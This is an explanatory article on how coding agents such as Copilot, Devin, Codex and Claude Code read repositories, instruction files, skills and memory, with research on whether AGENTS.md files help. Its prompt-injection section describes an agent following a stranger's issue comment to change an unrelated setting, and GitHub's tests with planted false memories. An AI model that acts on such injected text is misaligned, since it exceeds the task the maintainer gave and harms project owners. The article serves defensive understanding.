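# How commercial coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin read repositories, what they are allowed to do, and how injected instructions reach them

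## What is an autonomous coding agent, and how does it turn an issue into a pull request?

A coding agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands, until it finishes a task. Some coding agents run on a programmer's own computer while the programmer watches. A cloud agent works unattended on the vendor's machines and reports back, usually with a proposed set of changes. GitHub Copilot, from the code-hosting company GitHub, and Devin, from the start-up Cognition, are both cloud agents, and large firms use them on everyday software. Citigroup's chief executive has said that 14,000 of the bank's engineers use Devin (Shao, 2026, *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*). These agents have to read a lot of text before they can change anything, and on a public project strangers may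 have written much of it.

### Repositories, issues and pull requests

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, a folder with a complete history of who changed what. A branch is a parallel version of the files where someone can work without changing the main version, and each saved step on a branch is a commit. Most repositories have a README, which explains what the software does and how to run it. Many also have a contribution guide with the maintainers' rules for outsiders, such as which tests to run before submitting a change. A growing number contain instruction files written for agents.

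An issue is a bug report or request on a project's page. On a public project, almost anyone can write an issue or comment on one. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, which the platform displays as a diff, a line-by-line view of what the author added and removed. Other people comment, ask for corrections and, if they are satisfied, merge the changes into the main version of the code.

Continuous integration (CI) workflows are scripts that the hosting platform runs automatically on events such as a new issue or pull request. They typically run tests, but some also publish releases, which requires secrets (passwords, keys and other credentials that the project stores for programs to use). A program that acts on a repository also needs a token, a credential that lets it read files, post comments or push code on somebody's behalf.

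### The agent loop

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, and it keeps no memory between calls. The program around it makes up for both limits. It gives the model a list of tools, each with a short description, and carries out the model's requests to use them.

Call the starting input C₀. It contains the vendor's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, any instruction file that the product loads automatically, and the task. At step t the model reads the whole of Cₜ and produces an output aₜ. If aₜ is a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request, gets a result oₜ (a file's contents, say, or the messages from a failed test), and appends both:

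Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + aₜ + oₜ

The program then calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of a tool request, or when the program reaches a time or spending limit. Because each tool result stays in the input, a sentence the model read at step 3 can still affect what it does at step 30.

The model's input has a maximum length, called the context window, which vendors measure in tokens (fragments of words). Large repositories don't fit, so the agent has to select which parts to include. At its launch, the Copilot agent used what GitHub called advanced retrieval augmented generation, in which a search engine looks for relevant code and adds it to the model's input. The model also opens files as it works. When the running record gets too long, products commonly replace its older parts with a summary.

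### A language option, step by step

Take a small, fictional recipe site with menus in English only. The steps below follow GitHub's descriptions of its cloud agent.

A visitor opens an issue asking for a Spanish option in the settings menu and attaches a screenshot. Two other people comment on where the switch should go. None of them has any role in the project, but the model may receive the screenshot and everything they wrote. GitHub said at launch that its agent draws on related discussions and can view images in an issue.

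The maintainer reads the issue. This is the first and easiest point for a person to intervene. She can rewrite the request, delete a comment, or decide that the site does not need Spanish. If she goes ahead, she assigns the issue to Copilot much as she would assign it to a colleague. GitHub's *Pick the repository and base branch when assigning issues to Copilot* (2025) announced a box for further instructions at this point, so her words enter the model's input alongside the visitors'. The agent responds only to people with write access to the repository, so the visitor could not have started it, but the model can still read text written by people without that access.

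The service then boots a virtual machine (a temporary computer in software), copies the repository onto it and installs what the site needs. Any instruction file enters the model's input at around this point, without the model having chosen it. If the maintainer asked for a plan, she can approve or correct it before the agent writes any code, an option introduced with GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). For example, if the plan includes translating every recipe, she can limit it to the menus.

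The model searches the code for "language", then opens the README, the settings page and the file that holds the English labels. Each step adds text to its input. It writes a matching Spanish file, adds an entry to the menu and runs the tests. One test fails because a label has no Spanish version. The error message is added to the input, and the model supplies the missing label and runs the tests again. Command output can also include messages from packages that the site uses but other people wrote. Some projects also connect the agent to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to data and tools, and whatever those services return is added to the input too.

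While the agent works, the maintainer can read the session log and send a follow-up message. She may not do either, since a cloud agent's appeal is that it can work unsupervised.

Before it finishes, the agent runs the project's tests and linter (a program that flags likely mistakes and poor style). GitHub's documentation lists three further checks on the new code: a scan for security flaws, a scan for secrets left in the files, and a lookup of any added packages in a database of known vulnerabilities. The agent works on a separate branch with a readable name such as copilot/add-language-option, a naming pattern introduced in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025). In 2025 the agent opened a draft pull request as soon as it started. Since March 2026 it can leave the changes on the branch until the maintainer has looked at the diff and asked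 for a pull request.

The maintainer then reviews the agent's pull request. CI workflows don't run on it until someone with write access approves them. The maintainer notices that the site doesn't save the chosen language when a visitor leaves, and says so in a comment. The comment goes to the model as new input, the loop runs again, and the agent produces a revised version. If the project requires reviews, the person who gave Copilot the task cannot approve the result, so a colleague also reads the diff and merges it.

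A team can also automate part of this last stage. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026), the Copilot desktop app, which GitHub released as a preview in June 2026, has a feature called Agent Merge. It can repair failing checks, respond to reviewers and complete the merge, and developers decide which of these steps to allow.

### From Copilot Workspace to unattended agents

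GitHub launched Copilot in 2022 as an autocomplete tool that suggested a few lines at a time, and added a chat version in 2023. In April 2024, GitHub opened a technical preview of Copilot Workspace, which could start from an issue and produce changes across many files. GitHub extended the preview to all paying Copilot customers in December 2024.

Copilot Workspace stopped at each stage so the user could edit the result. According to the Q&A on the *Copilot Workspace* page of GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, the system first read the code and wrote a specification with two lists, one of how the software currently behaved and one of how it should behave after the change. It then wrote a plan naming every file it intended to create, change or delete, with the actions for each. Finally, it produced the diff. If the user changed anything at one stage, Workspace regenerated everything after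 it. The pull request went out in the user's name, with a comment linking to a read-only copy of the session.

GitHub Next included these pauses for review because longer code takes more effort to check and is more likely to contain a mistake, whereas anyone can judge a three-line suggestion at a glance and ignore it if it is wrong. A user who has already corrected the specification and the plan knows which files the diff should change and how. GitHub Next based this argument on design experience and gave no measurements, but it is plausible. It applies to security as well as bugs, because a reviewer with a list of expected files is more likely to notice a change that nobody asked for.

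The Copilot Workspace preview closed on 30 May 2025. The group's notice, *Copilot Workspace Sunset* (idan, 2025), presented it as a research project that had served its purpose. Workspace was the group's second attempt at making suggestions across a whole repository. The first was a bot that people summoned into a pull request, at a time when the models "weren't quite strong enough". The notice pointed users to the new Copilot coding agent and to the agent mode in Microsoft's code editor, but conceded that neither was an exact match. Some users were unhappy, and one replied that Workspace had given developers more control and more ways to guide the agent, which had helped with complicated changes.

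The coding agent had gone into public preview on 19 May 2025, when GitHub (2025) invited customers to assign issues to Copilot as they would to another developer. Unlike in Workspace, Copilot is recorded as the author of the agent's commits, with the person who started the task as co-author. By March 2026 GitHub had renamed the product Copilot cloud agent and brought back a plan that the user could approve, though the agent produces one on request, whereas Workspace included one in every task. GitHub has since gone further towards delegation. In October 2026 GitHub (2026) described projects in which a person states a goal and Copilot runs as many agents as the work needs, then returns with pull requests or other results. Teams can also set the cloud agent to start on a schedule or when an event occurs, such as the opening of an issue.

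Devin worked unattended from the start. In March 2024, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described an agent with its own command line, code editor and browser inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Wu is the chief executive of Cognition, which uses "first AI software engineer" as a slogan. According to Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*, Devin can now run on the user's own computer as well as in the cloud. People can also start it by mentioning it in a Slack or Teams conversation, which adds that conversation to the text it reads.

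According to Exame's *Vale a pena usar o Devin?* (2026), Cognition also sells Devin Desktop, an editor that replaced its Windsurf product in June 2026. In Exame's assessment, Devin does best on bounded tasks with a clear test of success. When it hits an unexpected error, it tends to add increasingly complicated fixes, and a developer has to stop the session and redirect it. In November 2026 Cognition added Devin Bots, which divide a project among several Devin agents and can work on it for weeks.

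Neowin's *Microsoft takes on OpenAI Codex with the new GitHub Copilot coding agent* (2025) reports that OpenAI launched Codex as a cloud agent in May 2025, days before GitHub announced its agent. Anthropic's Claude Code began as a command-line tool that ran on the programmer's own machine. Codex and Claude Code still have the same names in late 2026, and both companies now also sell always-on general assistants, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet, that can work with them.

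Google's agent, Jules, appeared on 19 May 2025 and left beta that August. According to Google's *Changelog* (2025), it worked in a fresh virtual machine and opened pull requests, and a user could start it by adding the label "jules" to an issue. Google decided to close Jules at the end of October 2026, according to Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026). Existing projects become read-only after 11 November 2027, according to TechRadar's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent*. Its replacement is Antigravity, a platform that Google (2025) introduced in November 2025 for running several agents across an editor, a command line and a browser.

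### Prompt injection

In the recipe site example, a comment under the issue might also ask whoever does the work to alter an unrelated setting. A human contributor would probably find this odd and ask the maintainer about it, but an agent might simply make the change. This would be a prompt injection, in which a model receives text from a third party as data but follows it as an instruction. The instruction has to come from a third party, so a bad order that the user gives the agent directly doesn't count. Here the maintainer asked for a Spanish menu, and someone else's comment led the agent to change the setting.

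The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types part of a database command into a form and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately. The database parses the command before it handles the input, so the input can't become part of the command.

Language models have no equivalent step. In the formula above, the maintainer's request is in C₀ and a stranger's comment may arrive in C₀ or in some later oₜ, but the model receives everything as one sequence of model tokens and chooses its next action based on the whole sequence. Vendors insert markers that show which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give the user's part more weight. This helps, but it works more reliably in some situations than in others,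 and no separate mechanism stops a sentence in a file from influencing the next action.

Better markers would not fully solve the problem, because agents are supposed to follow some of the instructions they find. The visitor's issue is itself a request from a stranger, and the agent's job is to carry it out. A README may also give the command for running the tests, and an agent that ignored it would do worse work. A filter that removed every imperative sentence from repository text would therefore remove much of what makes the text useful. The agent has to judge which requests fall within the task the maintainer meant to give, and the maintainer may have given that task just by clicking "assign".

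Vendors design their products assuming that this judgement will sometimes fail. Shao describes Cognition's network controls around Devin Bots as a way to prevent unauthorized data transfers even when a model has followed malicious instructions in something it read.

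## Which files in a repository does an agent read, and when?

In the recipe site's repository, an instruction file would have been in the model's input before the model did anything, whereas the README got there only because the model opened it. Both are text files, and the same person may have written them, but GitHub's software looks for instruction files by name and doesn't look for READMEs.

Text from a repository can reach the model in four ways. In automatic loading, the product puts a file into C₀, the starting input, before the model chooses what to read. In on-demand reading, the model opens a file that appears relevant during the task. The contents arrive as a tool result, oₜ. A prebuilt index is a searchable or summarized copy of the repository that the vendor's service prepares in advance, and the model receives the parts that match a search. Stored memory consists of notes that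 an agent wrote in an earlier session.

According to the lecture slides in UT Austin's *Repository memory*, memory that always loads uses tokens in every future session, while memory that the agent retrieves uses none until it is needed. Always-loaded memory is also sent back to the model at each step within a session, along with everything else in C₀. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation as long as the beginning of the input stays the same. This reduces the repeated computation, but the file still takes up part of the context window. With on-demand reading, the model can miss a relevant file because it has to judge relevance before reading it. For example, a rule about translations in a contribution guide has no effect if the model never opens the guide.

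### How Codex assembles its instructions

AGENTS.md is the instruction file with the widest support. It is an open standard under the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. Meta, which includes one in a software kit for wearable devices, describes it as a complement to the README, with one file for people and the other for agents. The format is ordinary Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks) and has no required fields, so a lot depends on how each product finds the file and where in the input it goes. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* gives Codex's procedure in enough detail to follow:

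1. Codex looks in the user's own Codex folder for a file named AGENTS.override.md and, failing that, for AGENTS.md. It takes the first one that isn't empty. This is the global file, which applies to every project the user works on.
2. It finds the project root. By default this is the folder that contains .git, where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history, though OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows how to choose other markers. If Codex finds no root, it checks only the working directory, the folder in which the user started it.
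3. It walks down from the root to the working directory. In each folder on the way it tries AGENTS.override.md, then AGENTS.md, then any fallback names the user has configured, such as TEAM_GUIDE.md. It takes at most one file per folder.
4. It joins the files with blank lines between them, the global file first and the one nearest the working directory last.
5. It stops adding text when the combined size reaches a limit, which is 32 KiB (32,768 bytes) unless the user changes it.

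An override file in a payments folder replaces only the AGENTS.md in that folder, and the root file still loads. If the root file and the override file give different test commands, the model receives both, because no program removes the conflicting rule. OpenAI says the later file overrides the earlier one because it appears later in the combined prompt, so the precedence depends on the model giving more weight to later text.

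Codex also stops looking for instruction files at the working directory. It reads the root file but none from the folders below when started at the repository root, and up to four project files when started three folders down. Codex loads these files once per run, so edits take effect at the next start.

Because Codex joins the files from the root down, the size limit can cut the guidance closest to the task, which is supposed to take precedence. For example, the recipe site might have a 20 KiB AGENTS.md at its root with general house rules, a 10 KiB one in the web pages folder, and a 6 KiB one in the menus subfolder. If the maintainer has no global file and starts Codex in the menus folder, the root and web files are kept in full and use 30 KiB, which leaves 32 − 30 = 2 KiB for the menus file. At least 4 KiB of that file is lost, perhaps including a line near the end that requires every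 label to have a Spanish version.

The maintainer may not notice the cut. *The AGENTS.md Bloat Problem* (2026), a post on an independent blog about Codex, reports that Codex gives no warning in the interface or the logs. OpenAI suggests raising the limit or splitting the instructions across nested folders. Splitting helps only if it moves text off the path that Codex walks. Moving 5 KiB from the root file into the web file would not help someone working on the menus, because the three files would still total 36 KiB. Moving it into a server folder would help, because Codex would no longer load it for that session.

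Other vendors set different limits. Cognition caps each AGENTS.md at 16 KiB and doesn't apply that cap to the total. If Devin loaded all three files, it would lose the last 4 KiB of the root file and keep the web and menus files whole. It would also receive a notice of the cut and could then open the full file. Claude Code, started in the menus folder, would load the equivalent CLAUDE.md files in full, because Anthropic's limit for files loaded at launch is 4 MiB each. Anthropic still recommends fewer than 200 lines per file, because the model is less likely to follow longer ones. Cognition's design seems the most forgiving here, because the notice gives the model a reason to read the rest.

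### What authority an instruction file has

OpenAI's interface gives each part of the model's input a role that indicates how much weight that part should have. In descending order, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Before the user's typed request, Codex inserts a developer message about the sandbox, any developer instructions from the user's settings, a user message with the collected instructions, and another describing the local environment. InfoQ (2026), summarizing Bolin's account, places AGENTS.md in this input list and not in the system-level instructions. An AGENTS.md file committed to the repository therefore has the same role as the user's typed request.

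Claude Code similarly delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic calls its contents "context, not enforced configuration". The model tries to follow the file but may not succeed, particularly if the instructions are vague or contradictory. For a rule that must always hold, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point whatever the model does.

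Codex treats a repository's settings more strictly than its prose instructions. It ignores a project's .codex folder, which can contain configuration, hooks and rules, unless the user has marked the project as trusted. Even in a trusted project, it refuses settings that would redirect credentials. OpenAI's list of what Codex ignores in an untrusted project covers the .codex folder but doesn't include AGENTS.md.

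### Instruction files in Claude Code, Copilot and Devin

Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md in the working directory and in every folder above it, even beyond the project root. It orders them from the top of the file system downward, so the nearest file comes last, as in Codex. It loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md later, when the model reads or edits a file in that subfolder, so a session that begins at the root can still pick up the rules for the menus.

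By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no project CLAUDE.md in the working directory or the directories above it. A private CLAUDE.local.md, which a programmer keeps out of the shared repository, has the same effect as a CLAUDE.md. Someone who adds a personal note about indentation can therefore stop Claude Code from loading the team's AGENTS.md on their machine. A setting makes Claude Code load both, but the user has to know that the problem exists.

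Automatically loaded text can also outlast text the model found for itself. When a session gets long, Claude Code replaces the conversation history with a summary and reloads the project's full root CLAUDE.md from disk. It reloads CLAUDE.md files from subfolders when the model next works there, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation can disappear.

Copilot's cloud agent accepts more kinds of file. GitHub's *Support for different types of custom instructions* lists four:

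- a repository-wide file, copilot-instructions.md, in the .github folder;
- path-specific files, which apply when Copilot works on files matching a pattern, such as everything written in TypeScript;
- agent instructions in AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md;
- default instructions that an organization sets for all its repositories.

GitHub added support for AGENTS.md files, including nested ones, to Copilot coding agent in August 2025 (*Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*, 2025). It added organization-wide default instructions that November (*Copilot coding agent supports organization custom instructions*, 2025).

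GitHub ranks personal instructions highest, repository instructions next and organization instructions last, but Copilot sends all of them to the model. Personal instructions aren't on the cloud agent's list, so repository instructions rank highest for that agent. Among several AGENTS.md files, the nearest one takes precedence. GitHub says that Copilot's command-line version combines the applicable files and defines no general order between them.

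Vendors differ on whether a user's instructions or a project's should take priority when they conflict. Where Copilot supports personal instructions, the user's take priority. Codex places the project's files after the user's global file and, according to OpenAI, the project's files override it. Claude Code also places project rules after the user's, but Anthropic warns that the model may follow either one in a conflict. A team that uses all three products can't assume that the same user and project files will produce the same behaviour in each.

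Copilot and Devin also differ in which version of a file they use. When Copilot reviews a pull request, it uses the instructions from the base branch, the branch the changes would be merged into, so a contributor can't change the rules for reviewing a pull request by editing the instruction file in it. Devin reads skills from the branch it is working on. This is convenient for testing a new procedure, but the procedure takes effect before anyone has merged it.

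Devin looks for AGENTS.md before it starts coding, at the project root or elsewhere. It can also load rules from plugins, which are packages that combine skills with optional rules, hooks and connections to outside services. According to Cognition, individuals, organizations and enterprises can install plugins, and a repository can declare its own. A plugin may follow a branch of another repository, in which case new sessions automatically get whatever that repository's owners have merged into the branch, so the instructions can change without any edit to the project. Cognition flags such plugins as unpinned and lets administrators pin them to an exact version.

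According to Cognition's documentation, Devin's command-line version loads instruction files in the repository's root at the start of a session and those in subfolders when the agent works there. It also reads rules written for Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Code, unless the user turns these imports off. An agent may therefore still be receiving instructions from a forgotten file written for a tool the team no longer uses.

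### READMEs, contribution guides and skills

According to their documentation, none of these four products loads a README or CONTRIBUTING file by default. Copilot's list of instruction files includes neither. Codex ignores files whose names aren't on its list, and in OpenAI's sample project, a README beside a payments override is not part of the instructions. Devin doesn't automatically import general Markdown files. Claude Code loads a README only if an instruction file imports it.

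In each case the model can still open the file. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add a diagram to the README, and the model opens the named file with a command. A request to add a Spanish menu doesn't mention the contribution guide, and the model may never open the guide if it finds everything it needs in the code.

A project can change this by putting an @ sign before a file's path in CLAUDE.md, which makes Claude Code load that file as well. Imported files can import others, up to four levels deep. If CLAUDE.md only asks the model to read the README, the model still has to decide to open it. The first time an import points outside the working directory, Claude Code asks the user for approval, as a protection against files that other people commit to a shared project. Every session loads an imported README, so anyone who edits it for human readers also edits the agent's instructions.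 A Codex user could get a similar result by adding README.md to the fallback names, but only in folders that have no AGENTS.md.

README text also gets into instruction files indirectly. The first time someone creates a pull request with the cloud agent in a repository, Copilot posts a link for generating custom instructions. GitHub's suggested prompt tells the agent to read the README, the CONTRIBUTING file and all other documentation, test the build commands, and write up to two pages in copilot-instructions.md. Those pages must include a line telling future agents to trust the file and search only where it is incomplete or wrong. This saves time, which is GitHub's stated aim, but it also gives later sessions less reason to open the contribution guide, even if a maintainer has since changed it. Claude Code's /init command also drafts a CLAUDE.md from the codebase, and can draw on instructions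 written for Cursor or Copilot.

The way Claude Code loads a file can change the text the model gets. When it loads a CLAUDE.md automatically, it first removes block-level HTML comments, which maintainers use for notes to each other. If the model opens the same file with its reading tool, the comments remain.

Skills combine automatic and on-demand loading. A skill is a procedure stored in a file called SKILL.md, such as the steps for testing a site before opening a pull request. Cognition lists ten folders that Devin scans for skills in every repository, including folders named for Claude, Cursor, Codex and GitHub. Devin starts each session with the names and descriptions of all available skills. It adds a skill's full text to the input when the model selects it as relevant or the user asks for it by name, and the text stays there for the rest of the session. A skill's author can require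 that a user ask for it explicitly. Otherwise, whether the model uses the skill depends largely on its one-line description.

According to GitHub's *About agent skills*, Copilot similarly loads skills (folders of instructions, scripts and other resources) when they are relevant. These folders can be in any of three places in a repository or in the user's home directory. Cognition advises users of Devin's command-line version to prefer skills to always-on rules wherever possible, because long rules dilute the model's attention. Researchers have also tested whether always-on files improve an agent's work at all.

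Devin can also propose skills. For example, after it learns how to start a project's backend, it may show the user a draft SKILL.md with a button that creates a pull request. A person still has to merge the pull request before the file becomes part of the main version.

### Indexes, wikis and Devin's Knowledge

Copilot's cloud agent has had semantic search since March 2026. Semantic search compares meanings, so a search for "language" can find a settings file that only uses the word "locale", which an exact-text search would miss. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that tasks took 2% less time with no change in quality. The gain is small, probably because the agent could already search for exact text and try again with another word.

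The search relies on an index that GitHub builds in the background. The first build can take up to a minute for a large repository, and later updates usually take seconds. The index affects which existing files the model finds, but it adds no new claims about the project. The model still decides when to search.

Cognition's DeepWiki automatically indexes the repositories that a customer connects and writes a wiki about them, with summaries, architecture diagrams and links to the source code. According to Cognition, Ask Devin, the question-answering part of the product, uses the wiki to find relevant context. Customers can also plan work and start coding sessions from Ask Devin. A free public version of DeepWiki covers open-source projects on GitHub.

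Developers can steer a project's wiki with a file called .devin/wiki.json. The file lists the pages to write and can include up to 100 notes of 10,000 characters each, for example on which folders are important. If the file exists, DeepWiki creates exactly the listed pages. On the recipe site, if nobody had updated wiki.json since before the menus folder existed, the wiki would have no page on the menus. Somebody asking where to add a Spanish option would get less help, though the code would still be searchable.

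Devin's Knowledge feature is a collection of notes, each with a trigger describing when it applies. Cognition's *Knowledge Onboarding* explains that Devin generates some of these notes from a repository's READMEs, file structure and contents. It also imports specialized files, including AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, .cursorrules and files ending in .rules or .mdc, and keeps the notes up to date with them. README content can therefore reach a Devin session through a note, without the model opening the README. Cognition recommends that customers check the generated notes for completeness and accuracy. Otherwise, an outdated build command in a README could reappear as organizational advice with no obvious sign of its source.

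People write notes for Devin, and Devin suggests others based on their feedback. By default, Devin retrieves a note when the note's trigger matches what it is working on. If a team pins a note to one repository or to all of them, Devin always uses it there. Users can switch off notes in their own sessions, and the session chat lists the notes Devin used.

As of November 2026, Cognition's documentation lists Knowledge as deprecated. The company is gradually moving existing notes into skills inside plugins, where a description replaces the trigger. Devin manages these plugins outside the customer's repository. This avoids cluttering the project, but someone who reads every file in the repository won't see all the guidance that Devin receives. A skill committed to the repository is easier to check because it appears in diffs and has a history.

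### Memory

In the recipe example, the maintainer's comment about saving the chosen language started the loop again. Copilot originally had to explore the repository afresh in each such session. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* announced that it now keeps context between sessions on the same pull request. It therefore doesn't have to open the same files repeatedly, and what it read while writing the first version can affect the revision.

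Copilot Memory carries facts between tasks. GitHub (2026) gives the example of a version number that has to match in the client code, the server code and the documentation. Copilot's review agent detects the pattern and calls a tool that stores a short memory containing the fact, a reason for keeping it, and citations to the three lines that support it. When an agent next starts a session in that repository, Copilot includes the most recent memories in the agent's prompt. The agent should check the cited lines on the current branch before relying on the fact. It can store a corrected version if the code contradicts the memory, or store the memory again with a new date if the code supports it and it is useful.

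A memory can become wrong when the code changes, or when the team abandons the branch where an agent learned a convention. GitHub considered a separate service to clean up the memories, but judged that at its scale this would add a lot of engineering complexity and model costs. The service would still have needed a way to reconcile changes when an agent reads a memory. GitHub says that Copilot can keep facts from pull requests that were closed without merging, and relies on the check to stop them from affecting later work. Unused memories disappear after 28 days, but the timer may reset whenever Copilot validates and uses a memory, so a useful one can last much longer.

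The agent can remember facts about a repository only from activity by users with write access, and owners can review and delete those facts. This rule limits who can start the work that produces a fact, but not whose text the agent reads during that work. Each fact must still cite code.

GitHub tested the system by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents consistently caught and corrected them. These errors were fairly easy to catch, since following the citation would expose them. A misleading conclusion drawn from a real, relevant line would be a harder test. The model also makes this check because it is prompted to, and the memory is already in its input by then. GitHub says in its documentation that Copilot uses only validated facts, but a prompt can't guarantee that.

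There is better evidence that memory is useful. In an A/B test by GitHub, developers merged 90% of the cloud agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it did not. For code review, 77% of feedback on comments was positive with memory, compared with 75% without it. GitHub calls both differences highly significant. Merged pull requests can still contain mistakes, but a gap of seven percentage points in real use is substantial. In March 2026, GitHub turned memory on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026), but businesses have to enable it themselves.

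Claude Code's automatic memory is more private. It saves notes to the user's machine about preferences, corrections, ongoing work and where to find outside information, and skips anything the model could work out from the code. Each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file, whichever comes first, and the model opens the longer notes when it needs them. Devin's memory is also personal to each user and saves automatically.

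### Comparing the sources

In the table below, apparent authority means the authority that text given to the model appears to have, based on its role, its position or how the product introduces it. Vendors document roles and priorities for only some of these sources, so several entries are interpretations of the design rather than official rankings.

| Source | When it enters the input | Usual author | Apparent authority |
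|---|---|---|---|
| Global or personal instructions | Start of session, where the product supports them | The user | High; first priority in Copilot, but project files come later in Codex and Claude Code |
| Organization instructions in Copilot | Start of session | The organization's administrators | Standing guidance, ranked below the repository's |
| Instruction file at the project root | Start of session | Maintainers, or an agent they asked to draft it | High; same role as the user's request in Codex and Claude Code |
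| Instruction file in a subfolder | Start of session if Codex or Claude Code starts there; Claude Code and Devin's command-line version can also load it later | The team responsible for that folder | High for that folder; often meant to override broader rules |
| Skill | Description at the start, full text when the model or user invokes it | Maintainers, colleagues or plugin authors | A procedure to follow |
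| Devin Knowledge (deprecated) | When a trigger matches, or always if pinned | Colleagues, or Devin working from READMEs and code | Advice from the organization |
| Semantic index | When the model searches | Whoever wrote the matching code | Information about the project |
| DeepWiki | When Ask Devin looks for context | Generated from the code, steered by maintainers | Reference material |
| Copilot Memory | Most recent entries at the start | An agent in an earlier session | A claim to check against the code |
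| Claude Code's automatic memory | Index at the start, longer notes on demand | The model, from the user's corrections and its own work | Background about the user and project |
| README, CONTRIBUTING file and other documentation | When the model opens it, unless an instruction file imports it | Maintainers and past contributors | Information, though often phrased as instructions |
| Assigned issue and its comments | With the task | Almost anyone, on a public project | Part of the request itself |

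## Do instruction files improve the agent's work?

Controlled experiments have mostly found that instruction files change how an agent works without measurably changing how often it solves the task. The files can also make the work more expensive, because agents tend to run the tests and tools that a file mentions. They have a much stronger effect on whether the agent follows coding conventions, which most of these experiments didn't score.

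### Success rates and cost

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The researchers used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark built from GitHub issues in 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file written by its developers, so the researchers built a second benchmark, CTXBench, from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written one.

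The researchers narrowed 5,694 pull requests to 138 tasks. Each task has a description, the code as it stood before the change, and tests that a correct solution should pass. Many of the original pull requests had vague descriptions and no tests, so a language model wrote the task descriptions and new tests. The researchers checked both by hand and removed overly strict requirements from the tests for 25 tasks.

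Each agent tried every task once with no instruction file and once with a file that a model had written using the product's recommended setup command. On CTXBench, it also tried each task with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved only if all its tests passed. The CTXBench success rates were:

| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
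| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Each model's rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the individual rows are noisy. The researchers therefore used a test that compares the conditions within each model and combines the results. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the files had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

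Neither model-written files (p = 0.37) nor developer-written files (p = 0.21) made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. On SWE-bench Lite, model-written files lowered the average success rate by about half a percentage point, which was also not significant (p = 0.87). The only significant difference was between developer-written and model-written files (p = 0.038), at about four percentage points, or 7% in relative terms. This is fairly weak evidence, because one of the four comparisons could be significant by chance.

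One earlier version of the abstract said that the files "tend to reduce" success, and another reported "no improvement". The latest version says that they don't generally improve success, which fits the test results best. The data don't show that the files do harm, and they don't rule out that developer-written files help by a few points.

The effect on cost is clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench. Developer-written files raised it by about 19% on average across the four models. All these increases were statistically significant.

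Much of the extra cost came from agents following the files' instructions. With a file present, they ran more tests, searched more and read more files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. GPT-5.2 also produced 20% more reasoning on CTXBench with developer-written files. Some of the extra work was wasted. GPT-5.1 mini often searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes more than once, even though the text was already in its input.

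### Why another experiment found a saving

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues found in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) that Codex worked faster with an instruction file. They asked Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, to recreate 124 merged pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. Each pull request changed at most 100 lines in at most five files.

The median running time fell from 98.6 seconds to 70.3, or 29%. Median output fell from 2,925 tokens to 2,440, or 17%. Both drops were statistically significant, but a rise of about 3% in median input was not. The researchers didn't test whether the code was correct. They checked 50 of the results by hand, but only to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt.

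Only Gloaguen and colleagues measured success, so the two papers don't contradict each other on it. A faster run can still produce a wrong result. A run can also take less time without costing less. A model produces its output piece by piece, so an agent that writes less usually finishes sooner, but the bill also covers everything the model reads at each step.

That doesn't fully reconcile the two studies' results. Mean input and output both fell in Lulla and colleagues' runs, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues saw more steps and more reasoning from a closely related model in the same product. The tasks and files probably account for some of the difference. Lulla and colleagues used only small changes and chose instruction files that covered conventions, architecture and a project description. CTXBench's original pull requests changed 119 lines on average, and one changed 1,973.

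Lulla and colleagues suggest that a description of the repository saves the agent from exploring. This is plausible for small changes, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed.

### Loading the whole file or reading on demand

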